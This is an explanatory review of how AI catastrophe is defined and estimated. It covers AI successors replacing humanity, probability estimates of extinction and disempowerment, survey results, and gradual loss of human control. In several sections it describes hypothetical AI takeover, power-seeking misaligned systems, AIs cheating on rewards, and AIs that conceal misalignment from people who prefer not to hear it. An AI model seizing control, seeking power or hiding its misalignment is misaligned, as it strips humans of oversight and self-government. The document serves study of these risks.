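| There is more than one of them | 0.9 | Developers expect to run many AIs, and the distances between stars would force separate minds |
| They care about each other | 0.99 | Beings that want to have fun would want to have it together |
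| They get bored | 0.9 | AI agents need some way to break out of repetitive loops |
| They don't cheat on their own rewards | 0.8 | An agent that cheats can't complete long tasks, so developers will have to solve the problem |
| They keep seeking out new things to learn | 0.9 | Successful agents so far have done this |

The product is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.46. Pressman lowered this to a third because his list was incomplete. He also estimated a 50% chance that successors would have a feeling of free will, but left it out because he didn't think a good future required it. Including it would have cut the product to 0.23.

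He then multiplied the chances of losing each trait to estimate the probability that nothing of value survives, and got about 0.0000004. He admitted that this seemed a little extreme and that his inputs were rough.

Readers objected that multiplying the probabilities assumes the traits are independent. This may not be a serious problem for the 0.46, because multiplication also works if each figure is the chance of a trait given all the traits above it. At least one figure makes sense only that way, since successors can't have a 99% chance of caring about each other if there is only a 90% chance that others exist. If the remaining figures are separate estimates, the chance that successors have every trait on the list could be anywhere from 0.29 to 0.80, depending on how often the traits occur together.

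The objection is a much bigger problem for the tiny figure for losing everything. That figure includes only a 1% chance that the successors don't care about each other, but if there is just one mind, it certainly doesn't care about any others, so the chance should be 100%. Correcting that alone raises the figure a hundredfold, to 0.00004. If the same fault in training tended to remove several traits together, the true figure could be as high as 0.1 without changing any of Pressman's individual estimates.

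The chance of a nearly worthless future also depends on how the traits combine to produce value. The 0.0000004 is the chance of losing all six, but on Yudkowsky's view, losing one can be enough to make the future nearly worthless. If every trait in the table is essential, the chance of that outcome is 1 − 0.46 = 0.54, or about two thirds on the lowered estimate. The same six guesses can therefore support either the view that a worthless future is very unlikely or the view that it is more likely than not. Adding ten more essential traits at 0.9 each lowers the chance of having all sixteen to 0.16.

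Even a successor with all of these traits could be bad. The standard example of a bad successor is the paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. It could be conscious, live among others it cares about, dislike repetition and love learning, and still want paperclips more than anything else. Most of the table describes how a mind works, but Yudkowsky was at least as worried about what the mind would want.

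Part of Pressman's answer is that different AI models trained on data about the same world come to represent it in similar ways, which makes them less alien than Yudkowsky expected. But the evidence for this comes mostly from the stage of training in which models learn to predict existing data, and the similarity may not last as developers do more of the training by trial and reward. A successor that starts out conscious might also redesign itself without consciousness if it didn't value the experience, unless intelligence requires awareness, as some of Pressman's readers suspect.

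#### What the estimate is for

Pressman wanted the estimate so he could compare two risks, which he described as buttons. The pause button halts AI development for thirty years. It has a 15% chance of causing a nuclear war that kills about 95% of people and leaves the survivors unable ever to rebuild industrial civilisation. The AI button has a 10% chance of AIs killing everyone and then filling the universe with a civilisation worth 70% of what humans would have achieved. He would press the AI button if the successors were recognisably like us and the pause button if they were paperclip maximisers.

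If a good human future is worth 1 and permanent poverty on Earth is worth about 0, the pause button has an expected value of 0.85. The AI button has an expected value of 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.97 if the successors are good, and 0.90 if they are worthless. On Pressman's numbers, the AI button has the higher expected value in both cases, so his opinion of the successors doesn't affect the choice.

How good the successors are would matter if AI were the larger danger. With a 20% chance that AIs kill everyone, the AI button is worth 0.94 if the successors are good and 0.80 if they are worthless. Using his one-in-three chance of good successors, it is worth about 0.847, slightly less than the pause. So people who agree on the risk of extinction could still disagree about a pause, only because they disagree about how good the successors would be.

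In the calculation, killing everyone alive today also matters only through its effect on the total value of the future, though Pressman does say that creating a murderous successor on purpose would be an atrocity.

### The wrong of dying out

Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, distinguishes the process of going extinct, which could involve great suffering or none, from the state of being extinct, in which no humans are left to suffer or enjoy anything. Most arguments about AI successors concern one or the other, and people easily misunderstand each other if they don't say which.

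In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) sorts philosophical positions on human extinction into equivalence views, further-loss views and pro-extinctionist views, and applies them to an AI whose values do not match ours.

On an equivalence view, extinction is bad only because of how it comes about. If AIs kill everyone, this is terrible for the same reasons as any mass killing. If people freely decide not to have children, and nobody suffers from the decision, nothing bad has happened. Both judgments stay the same whether or not AI successors flourish afterwards, so only the third of the facts varied above makes much difference.

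Further-loss views hold that the deaths are bad and that being extinct is bad too, because of everything that will now never happen. The successors matter on these views because they might make up for that loss. They could fully replace the lost well-being, but could continue human projects and traditions only in part, if at all. Greaves mentions work by Samuel Scheffler and Stefan Riedener on why losing those projects and traditions would be bad, for reasons that don't depend on adding up welfare.

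The difference is clearest when human extinction can't be prevented. Suppose an incurable virus will kill everyone within ten years, and people spend that time building conscious machines to carry on after them. On an equivalence view, the machines do nothing to make the extinction less bad. On a further-loss view based on well-being, they could preserve almost all of what would otherwise be lost. Someone who cares about human traditions might take comfort in the machines because they could continue those traditions.

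Pro-extinctionists think it would be better if humanity no longer existed, but they disagree about what should follow. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, also by Torres, separates philosophical pessimists and radical environmentalists, who want there to be no more creatures like us, from people in the technology industry who want intelligent machines to take our place. It puts Google co-founder Larry Page in the technology group. A pessimist who wanted suffering to stop would be horrified by the galaxy full of conscious machines that this group would love to see.

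A person can also object to replacement out of partiality to humans, even if they don't think humans are better than their successors. Parents can put their own child first without proving that the child is more valuable than a stranger's. Similarly, someone might accept that the successors' lives would be as good as ours and still want humans to survive.

It is hard to decide whom to be partial to. Partiality toward the people now alive is a strong reason to stop AIs from killing them, but no reason to regret a future in which they live well and choose not to have children. Partiality toward the whole species, including people not yet born, requires explaining why humans who might never exist have a better claim than AIs who might never exist. Shared ancestry is a possible answer, though people do not usually think that a closer genetic relationship gives one stranger more rights than another.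 Some are content to call favoring humans a preference, and many people do have it, but Hanson would say that he is arguing exactly that.

### How people judge extinction when asked

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war would end humanity's future. He predicted that most people would disagree.

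Schubert and colleagues tested this prediction. They asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 78% said yes. They then gave other participants a version of Parfit's question, which asked them to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills 100%. Participants who ranked these in the expected order then chose which difference in badness was larger, the one between no catastrophe and 80% or the one between 80% and 100%. The researchers counted those who chose the second as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

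The researchers assigned people at random to different versions of the question. One replaced humans with zebras. Another made people sterile instead of killing them. A third reminded participants to think about long-term consequences, and a fourth promised a very long and happy future if humanity survived. These are the shares who found extinction uniquely bad:

| Version of the question | British sample | American sample |
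|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% |
| Sterility instead of death | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder about the long term | 50% | 39% |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% |

Parfit was right that most people do not find extinction uniquely bad when asked the basic question. Oxford students gave similar answers, with 37% finding it uniquely bad in the basic version and 77% in the version that described a very good future. Among people who had named existential risk as their most important cause, 24 out of 28 found extinction uniquely bad even in the basic version.

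Schubert and colleagues concluded that people focus on the immediate deaths and tend to overlook the future unless something draws their attention to it. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert (2019) added that such judgements may be unusually unstable because most people have hardly thought about the subject. If a short reminder can double the share in Britain, it would be unwise to treat the basic result as the public's considered view.

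The sterility version is the closest these experiments come to humans fading out. When nobody was killed, more British participants thought that losing the future was the greater part of the harm. The increase among American participants was smaller and just missed statistical significance. But many people would count involuntary sterility as a serious injury, so these results are weaker evidence of how people would judge a world where everyone chose not to have children.

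None of the versions included AI successors. The one with the very good future largely ruled them out, because it described extinction as the permanent loss of all human knowledge and culture. AI successors might keep every book and continue to read them. Some participants who found extinction uniquely bad in that version might have answered differently if told this.

*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), a more recent survey with a similar limitation, asked people in the United States and China how they would judge human extinction within the next 100 years. In two American samples, 69% and 66% called it bad, about 7% called it good, and the rest said neither. In China, 70% called it bad and 9% called it good. Participants thought a painful extinction would be worse than a painless one, but on average they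 considered both bad, which is hard to reconcile with a pure equivalence view.

Their most popular reasons included the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who die. Good successors might resolve the worry about progress, and a peaceful ending would remove the worry about pain. Whether successors could fulfill the duty to future generations depends on whether those generations have to be human. But most participants had pictured a catastrophe with great suffering, so we can't infer from their answers what they would think of a gentle replacement by conscious machines.

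### Whether extinction is common ground

Andrew Critch and David Krueger, two AI researchers, preferred to define catastrophe as human extinction because people who disagree about values can still agree on that definition. Someone who cares about liberty and someone who cares about total happiness may never agree on what a good future looks like, but both can want humanity to survive.

People with equivalence views, people with further-loss views and people who are simply partial to humans all condemn AIs killing everyone. Hanson's talk of mind children doesn't commit him to approving of it, and even Pressman would accept only a risk of it, to avoid something he thinks worse. They would disagree about how bad it is, and Pressman's buttons show that this can change what a person is willing to do, but they could still work together to prevent it.

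People no longer agree when humans die out by choice and leave conscious, recognisable successors. Under the extinction criterion, this is still a catastrophe. Greaves says it need not be one, people with equivalence views have no objection to it, and Faggella might call it a success. Even when asked about extinction in general, close to a third of the participants in the American and Chinese surveys declined to call it bad.

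Some people who appear to agree may also mean different things by "human extinction." In an article for Salon (2023), Torres separated terminal extinction, in which *Homo sapiens* disappears forever, from final extinction, in which it disappears and leaves no successors. A person who would welcome replacement by AI can sincerely promise to help prevent human extinction and mean only the final kind. Someone else might make the same promise to keep human beings alive. The two could work together for years to stop AIs from killing people and not discover their disagreement until someone proposed a peaceful handover to AI.

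## AI takes control and leaves humans alive and comfortable

An AI takes permanent control without killing large numbers of people. Humans keep the Earth, or perhaps the whole solar system, and live long, healthy and pleasant lives there, but they have no say over the rest of the universe and no way to get one.

This future is a catastrophe under the control criterion but not under the extinction criterion. Under the value criterion, it depends on what the AI does with the resources it keeps. The AI seizes power against people's will in this scenario, which distinguishes it from a gradual loss of control without a takeover and from rule by a human government that nobody could remove.

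### Nesov's three levels

In *Levels of Doom*, Vladimir Nesov sorted futures into eutopia, disempowerment and extinction. Eutopia is a future that is good for humanity, which for Nesov requires more than comfort. People who want to become more than human must have the resources and freedom to do so, with no fixed limit on how much they can eventually matter. They might think faster, run several copies of themselves or move their minds out of biological bodies. A future in which an AI let a few people enhance themselves but gave them no real influence would not be eutopia.

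The difference between eutopia and disempowerment might not show for a long time. A child born under either could have a happy childhood and a good education. That child could eventually become a mind that helps decide what happens in other galaxies, but only in eutopia.

Nesov thinks that many arguments for expecting extinction work equally well for disempowerment. Yudkowsky expects a superintelligent AI to kill everyone, but most of his reasoning still applies if the AI cares about humans just enough to keep them alive. Humans would still lose control over the future of the universe, and objecting only that an AI would not bother to kill us does not refute that conclusion.

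Nesov's *Low P(x-risk) as the Bailey for Low P(doom)* (2025) argues that people who state a P(doom), their probability that AI leads to a catastrophe, often have only the most extreme outcomes in mind. Suppose an AI leaves humanity the solar system, when humans could otherwise have had a large part of the four billion galaxies within reach. Many people would not call that doom, but it fits Bostrom's definition of an existential risk because it drastically and permanently reduces humanity's potential. Nesov concludes that a P(doom) of 20% is compatible with a 90–98% chance of existential catastrophe. The 80% chance of avoiding doom would then include a 70–78% chance that humanity survives but is disempowered.

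The title refers to the motte and bailey, a debating move in which someone defends a modest claim when challenged but otherwise lets people believe a bolder one. Here the modest claim is that AI probably won't kill everyone, and the bolder one is that humanity's future is probably safe. Nesov has also described a similar move on the other side, by people who mainly fear extinction. They may talk about existential risk, which includes disempowerment, because that claim is easier to defend, although their listeners may not think disempowerment is bad or even avoidable.

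A low P(doom) doesn't always come from leaving disempowerment out of the definition. *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, a reply to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives a P(doom) of 2.6% and defines it as the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone. It adds a chance of about 8% that AI will be used to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways. Both estimates may be too low.

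### Whether anyone calls this doom

Some of Nesov's readers objected that mild disempowerment is not what anyone means by doom. One reader thought that people who count permanent disempowerment as doom are picturing something like *The Matrix*. Nesov agreed that people rarely count slight disempowerment as doom. He also accepted that many would not call it doom if humans kept only the solar system, but he considers that outcome strong disempowerment and an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense.

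Another reader thought Bostrom had chosen the wrong name in "existential risk". When people call a war existential for a country, they mean that it might destroy the country, and they would feel misled if the speaker meant only that the country might grow less afterwards. The reader argued that the term's meaning has already shifted, because few people who use it share Bostrom's concern for humanity's distant potential. Someone replied that there must be some term for losing most of what humanity could have achieved, regardless of who coined it.

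The same reader doubted that the case needs a category, because an AI that takes most of the universe and still respects people seems so unlikely. Nesov answered that a word's meaning should not depend on the speaker's forecast. Otherwise, two people with different expectations will use "doom" to mean different things in the same conversation without noticing.

One objection is that a future shouldn't count as doom just because humanity achieves only 1% of its potential. Similarly, the best thing that could happen at a party is meeting the person you will spend your life with. Most good parties are worth less than 1% of that, but people don't call them doomed.

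Polls on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where existential risk is a common subject, asked readers to choose the mildest scenario they would still call doom. The options ranged from catastrophic suffering, through extinction and a thousand humans living in a space station forever, to a future in which everybody gains but inequality grows. Two options closely resemble the case here. In both, the AI takes control without bloodshed and keeps humans from settling space, and human welfare rises rapidly. One includes a surveillance state, while control in the other is less intrusive.

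Only 21 people answered, and about 80% of them (about 17) did not count disempowerment as doom. The respondents had chosen to take part and were probably much more interested in the subject than the public is. A few may have come from LessWrong, where the author had also advertised the polls. The result is almost no evidence of how common the view is, but it shows that people who know the subject disagree about what "doom" means.

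Only twelve people estimated the chance that human-level AI would lead to mass loss of life, and their median answer was 15%. The median for disempowerment without mass death was also 15%, and so was the median P(doom), as one would expect if most respondents didn't count disempowerment as doom. Someone who gave 15% to each outcome and counted both would have a P(doom) of 30%.

One respondent counted even the light-touch takeover as doom, because it would greatly reduce the expected value of the long-term future. Another thought the situations in the middle of the scale could not last, since people who are powerless and in the way of the powerful "just end up dead". If this prediction about what AI would do is right, the comfortable case will never arise, but that doesn't affect how bad it would be if it did.

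### Whether sparing people is a sign of good values

A more interesting reply to Nesov is that this outcome isn't a catastrophe even by Bostrom's definition. That definition refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life", which could include AIs that humans built. If they count, the future is a catastrophe only if the AIs waste the universe by our standards. An AI that chose to leave the solar system to humans does not have completely alien values, so it will probably do broadly good things elsewhere too, even if humans would have done something different.

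The strength of this inference depends on how much an AI would give up by sparing people. The person who ran the forum polls estimated that avoiding overheating the Earth would delay an AI's expansion by about a month and lose it about one part in a trillion of the value it could get from the universe. An AI could therefore spare everyone even if it cared about humans a trillion times less than about something else. Sparing them would show that it cared about them a little, but would give little reason to expect it to run the world for their benefit.

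If a ruling AI spares people, that is some evidence that its values are good, but good values may still be unlikely. Suppose, for illustration, you think there is a 60% chance that the AI would care nothing for people, a 30% chance that it would care very slightly and otherwise want paperclips, and a 10% chance that its values would be broadly good. If only the uncaring AI would kill everyone, then learning that the AI in control has spared people should raise your estimate of good values from 10% to 25%, but an AI that mostly wants paperclips is still three times as likely.

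An AI might also spare people without caring about them. Some writers think it would do so because sparing them takes few resources and signals to other powerful AIs that it is willing to cooperate, or because it expects something stronger to succeed it one day and hopes for similar treatment. If an uncaring AI had a 50% chance of sparing people for such reasons, the fact that it spared them would raise the estimated probability that it has good values only to about 14%.

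So the AI's reason for sparing people matters. Nesov thinks an AI might keep some human-like sensibilities from its early training on human writing. If so, its mild kindness could come with curiosity, friendship and a dislike of repetition, and the rest of the universe might go fairly well, unless human values are as fragile as Yudkowsky thinks.

Keeping humans comfortable as well as alive adds little evidence that the AI cares about them. Nesov argued that an AI would gain nothing from making people's lives miserable or denying them medicine and basic freedoms, so treating them decently would also take few resources. A large sacrifice, such as giving humans a tenth of the galaxies, would be much better evidence that the AI cared about them a good deal, but in this scenario it gives up very little.

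### Self-government and the rest of the universe

People can call this future a catastrophe because they think self-government matters in itself, however well the AI treats humans, or because humans would lose the use of nearly all the universe's resources. Someone may hold both views, but different facts would change their mind about each.

Losing resources and losing self-government are separate objections to this outcome. If the AI gave humans half the galaxies but wrote all their laws forever, most of the objection about resources would disappear, but people would govern themselves no more than before. If it instead kept the galaxies but never interfered in the solar system, people there could hold elections, found religions and argue about taxes much as they do now. They would have a good deal of self-government, but they would have lost just as much of the universe as if the AI ruled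 them.

Anyone who cares about self-government will want to know who makes decisions inside human territory and whether people could dismiss the AI if they changed their minds. They may also ask whether humans could ever grow into minds able to share in the AI's decisions, as Nesov's eutopia requires. These questions would remain even if the AI used the other galaxies perfectly. In ordinary politics, self-government is partly insurance, because people who can remove a ruler can correct the ruler's mistakes. This scenario removes the need for insurance by assuming that the comfort lasts, but some people who reject the arrangement may not believe that assumption.

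If this outcome is bad because humans lose resources, then how bad it is depends mostly on what the AI does with them. If it fills other galaxies with conscious beings who live well, only someone who is partial to humans would have much reason to regret the loss.

The size of the loss also depends on whether value grows in proportion to resources. If each of the four billion galaxies has about a hundred billion stars, humans have kept one star out of 4 × 10^20. For a totalist, this is close to losing everything unless the AI creates good lives elsewhere. Others think the best things in life, such as love and knowledge, need only limited resources, and they might find a large share of the possible value in one solar system.

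Humans might have done badly even without a takeover. Suppose a free future is worth 100 if it goes well and 0 if humans destroy themselves, the comfortable solar system is worth 30, and the AI creates nothing of value elsewhere. If humans had a 90% chance of doing well, the takeover reduces expected value from 90 to 30, which is an existential catastrophe on Greaves's test at α = 0.5. If they had a 40% chance, expected value falls only from 40 to 30, which is not an existential catastrophe on that test. If they had a 20% chance, the takeover raises expected value from 20 to 30. Someone could accept all these numbers and still object to the loss of self-government.

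### Estimates that keep the outcomes apart

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano tried to clear up confusion about his views by giving several probabilities, where most people give one. He used "powerful AI" to mean AI good enough to make human labour obsolete.

| Outcome | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI because of a takeover | 11% |
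| Most humans die in those ten years for other reasons, such as a more destructive war | 9% |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future in those ten years | 46% |

The 46% includes all takeovers, the 9% for other mass deaths and another 15% for failures such as a permanent dystopia. Christiano's estimates imply an 11% chance of a takeover that most people survive, which includes the comfortable case and less pleasant ones. Someone who accepted all his guesses but thought all the takeovers in that 11% harmless would reduce the 46% to 35%.

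Christiano defines takeover as AIs governing the world without sharing our values or caring a lot about helping us, so his definition excludes a ruler that kept people comfortable because it cared deeply about them. He thought a takeover might not be an objectively terrible future, but expected it to be pretty bad on average because humanity would have given up control of its destiny. Whether the chance of everyone dying was 10% or 90% made little difference to his priorities. He also warned that he might say 33% one day and 66% the next, and that readers should treat his figures as having half a significant digit.

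Other writers have not always distinguished these outcomes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives a figure for extinction risk and then lists individual estimates, with Christiano at 46%, between Yoshua Bengio at 20% and Dan Hendrycks at over 80%. Christiano's estimate for most humans dying was 20%, the same as Bengio's listed figure. The paper includes a warning that people define doom differently, but a reader who looks only at the list would think Christiano considered extinction more than twice as likely as he did.

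His more recent public warning doesn't include a number. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him as seeing "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". The headline is about extinction, but people could survive an irreversible loss of control.

In his 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joe Carlsmith treated whether disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe as a separate step in his estimate. He multiplied the probabilities of six premises, estimating each on the assumption that the earlier ones were true. He later published estimates by superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events, in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*.

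| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI that can plan and act strategically becomes feasible | 65% | 80% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Aligned versions are much harder to build than misaligned ones that people would still want to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
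| They permanently disempower nearly all humans | 40% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |

Carlsmith's figures multiply to about 5%. Replacing only his figure for the last premise with the superforecasters' 40% would lower the total to about 2% without changing what he expects to happen. The superforecasters' overall estimate was 1%, and most of the gap between their estimate and his comes from the two premises before the last. According to *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of the report, Carlsmith raised his total to over 10% within about a year.

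He felt little pressure to adopt the superforecasters' 40%, because he thought the last premise was largely a matter of ethics. A good record at predicting elections or wars does not obviously qualify someone to judge how bad disempowerment would be. But the superforecasters may partly have been making a prediction, since how bad disempowerment would be depends on what the AIs would do afterwards.

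The earlier reviewers, whose comments Carlsmith collected in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, also disagreed about whether disempowerment would be a catastrophe. The philosopher David Thorstad gave the disempowerment premise only a 0.5% chance but was 98% sure that disempowerment would be a catastrophe. Leopold Aschenbrenner gave the premise a 20% chance and thought disempowerment was as likely as not to be a catastrophe, because uncorrected AI systems would probably have only subtly wrong values, and perhaps better ones than ours. Christian Tarsney was 80% sure that it would be a catastrophe, but thought it plausible that humans should have given the AIs power in the first place.

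Aschenbrenner answers the complaint about resources but not the one about self-government. Tarsney's reason could apply to both. These figures don't show how the reviewers would judge the comfortable case, however, because the premise also covers AIs that disempower people violently or treat them badly. A reviewer could be 95% sure that disempowerment would be catastrophic and still think a gentle version wouldn't be, if they considered that version very unlikely.

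### The wording of the AI Impacts surveys

The most widely quoted figures come from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Its main question on the subject is how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

The comfortable future is certainly permanent, but whether it is severe depends on whether severity means loss of power or harm to people's lives. Humans have lost all their power over the wider universe, but their lives aren't harmed. The word "similarly" doesn't help much, because respondents still have to decide in what respect disempowerment should resemble extinction. Two researchers with identical expectations could therefore give very different answers. A researcher who answers 10% might mean that extinction has a 10% chance, or that extinction has a 1% chance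 and disempowerment has a 9% chance.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the results of the survey's 2023 edition. Different researchers received different versions of the question, all covering the same combined outcome.

| What might cause extinction or severe disempowerment | Mean | Median | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 16.2% | 5% | 1,321 |
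| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 19.4% | 10% | 661 |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 14.4% | 5% | 655 |

Losing control of AI is one way AI advances could cause the outcome, so the outcome can't be more likely to result from loss of control than from AI advances in general. But the median estimate was twice as high when the question mentioned loss of control. Different people answered the two versions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine.

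Grace and colleagues also asked researchers to suppose that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and to divide 100% among long-run outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5% and the mean was 9%, well below the 16.2%. The gap may be because some researchers expect a disempowerment they would not call extremely bad. Having to make several probabilities add up to 100% could also have lowered the answers. Because the medians were similar, Grace and colleagues concluded instead that most of the extremely bad outcomes people had in mind were probably extinction or severe disempowerment. They did not ask about extinction and severe disempowerment separately, so these results cannot confirm either reading.

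They also presented the answers under the question of how likely AI is to cause human extinction, leaving out the rest of the wording. Journalists did much the same. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that the headlines all said, in some form, that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity.

AI Impacts published the next edition in September 2026, using answers it collected in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, the median answer to the general question doubled to 10%, while the mean rose from 16.2% to 18.3%. Across all three versions, 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%. About a tenth of those invited replied. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less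 in the venues AI Impacts drew its list from.

The rise in the median is reasonable evidence that researchers had become more worried, since AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes the editions as very similar in method. The rise doesn't show whether they had come to expect more deaths or more disempowerment. For the same reason, the new median isn't directly comparable with a figure for extinction alone. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at over 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). He is probably much more worried than the typical respondent, because his number is similar to the survey's but covers a narrower outcome and a much shorter period.

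The choice of respondents can affect the results more than the wording of the question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people at a Harvard event gave a mean of 50.5% on a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question before the discussion began. They had chosen to attend an event about existential risk, and they answered more than two years after the 2023 survey. Like the AI researchers, they gave one number for extinction and severe disempowerment together, so someone who expected everyone to die could have given the same answer as someone who expected a comfortable life under AI rule.

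## Humans hand over control gradually, with no takeover

In this case, firms, governments and individuals let AI systems make a few more of their decisions each year, usually because the systems do the work better or more cheaply, until people can no longer change course. People may be rich or poor by then. No AI has rebelled and nobody has seized power, so this case differs from a takeover that leaves people comfortable, even if daily life looks the same in both.

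A gradual handover is a catastrophe under the extinction criterion only if humans later die out. Under the value criterion, whether it is a catastrophe depends on what the AI systems do with the world. It seems to be a catastrophe under the control criterion, but that depends on whether someone who always follows good advice has lost the power to decide.

### Why institutions might stop serving people

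The best-known account, *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), starts from the observation that economies, cultures and states mostly give people what they want, though far from perfectly. This is partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These systems also can't run without human work and thought, so they have to keep people alive, fairly healthy and willing to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues think the importance of this dependence is easy to miss, because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it.

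In the United States, wages and other payments for labour make up about 60% of the economy, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Most people have money to spend because somebody wants their work. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, firms that insist on human staff and human approval will lose business to firms that don't. Most people will then lose their wages, and with them their influence over what the economy produces.

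The early years might seem good. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise while firms still need people for the tasks AI can't do, then collapse before automation is complete. People may also stop training for a profession once they expect AI to take it over, so human skill could disappear before AI can do the work.

Culture has depended on people too. An ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear when their communities fail, which limits how much harm it can do. That limit weakens if AI systems can write, spread and select ideas themselves. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and other companies' models can now adopt the same personality after a few lines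 of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because AI models reproduce it easily.

States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Governments that get most of their revenue from oil can be less responsive to their citizens, and the same might be true of a government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies. Police officers and soldiers can also refuse an order to fire on a crowd, a risk that a government with automated police wouldn't face.

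Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between the three systems can do harm as easily as good. The state could protect people whom the economy no longer needs, but companies can also use their money to shape both laws and public attitudes, as tobacco companies did for decades. A remedy in one system can also increase the strain on another. If a government replaces lost wages with a payment to every citizen, people have money again, but they now depend on the state for it, while the state no longer depends on their taxes. They can buy what they need only for as long as the government chooses to keep paying them.

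The process could stop at what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people stay wealthy but their share of influence shrinks towards nothing. They compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, who now have better tools and wider audiences for their art and traditions than ever, but little influence in the states around them. In absolute disempowerment, people can't even secure land, energy and food, because AI-run businesses outbid them. Kulveit and colleagues consider the relative kind an enormous loss of human potential even if nobody's quality of life falls, and they think the absolute kind could end in extinction. Someone who doesn't mind being powerless but comfortable might therefore still fear the process, if the comfort is unlikely to last.

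### Whether all humans would lose power

The researcher Tom Davidson raised the most detailed objections in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he described as very rough notes. He accepts that wages may vanish, but points out that people own companies and land. If AIs earn nothing for themselves, all income goes to the human owners of capital, and AI systems can invest it for them. Governments could also tax whatever the AIs did earn. On this view, the likely result is extreme inequality among humans, with a few people holding nearly all the power.

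Davidson also finds it hard to see how the leaders of the United States, China and the main AI companies would lose their own power. If developers had solved alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend), these leaders would have truthful, superhumanly intelligent assistants to warn them. He guessed that every human losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

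Jan Kulveit replied that formal power doesn't always remain real power. Britain's tax office still collects money in His Majesty's name, but the king now has almost no say over how it is spent, whereas centuries ago he had a lot. Another reader objected that English kings hardly lost power unnoticed, since Charles I was beheaded and James II was deposed. That is a fair point, and it makes the history look more like a series of takeovers. The example still shows that a title can outlast the control it once carried. But the power the kings lost went to other people, so the example is weak evidence that all humans could lose power at once.

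The two sides also disagreed about property. Kulveit argued that owners depend on the state to enforce their rights, so people who live on investments need the state to keep doing so. Davidson answered that this is already true. Someone replied that workers who lose their savings can still earn a living, while pensioners who lose their pensions may starve, and that everyone would be in the pensioners' position if wages disappeared.

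Much then depends on whether powerful people could agree to slow down. Suppose there are twenty AI companies. Each gains 10 by removing human oversight, but every company loses 1 each time any of them does this, because of the effects on society. A company that removes oversight is 9 better off than if it had kept it, whatever the others do, but if all twenty remove it, each gains 10 and loses 20. Davidson thinks a small group that deals with each other repeatedly, with AI to help it negotiate, could probably avoid this. One of Kulveit's co-authors was less hopeful, partly because no way of dividing the gains from cooperating is obviously correct. Leaders might also accept a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for letting their AIs do as they please afterwards, and anyone who refused could fall behind those who accepted.

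Davidson then built the best version of the argument he could. In it, about twenty leading companies sell AIs that don't seek power but aren't fully aligned. These AIs spend over 99% of the resources they manage on things no human would value. People come to believe that this is fine, and they prefer AIs that don't tell them otherwise. Nobody dies, so even the elites have little selfish reason to stop it. Davidson found this scenario more convincing than he had expected, though still unlikely. It assumes some misalignment, as he had said the plausible versions would, but one of Kulveit's co-authors thinks that is a very weak condition because current systems aren't aligned.

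#### Time to respond

A slow process should give people time to notice and respond. Davidson concluded that much of the work could wait until the problems were easier to see. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a related criticism of Kulveit and colleagues and of the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, whose account of slow catastrophes appears below. He argues that their scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse, and that the societies in them move towards disaster without serious opposition. He expects protest movements, counter-movements and countries that adopt AI at very different speeds. The expectation of advanced AI alone might cause a social rupture before the technology arrives, much as a rumour of bankruptcy can cause a run on a healthy bank.

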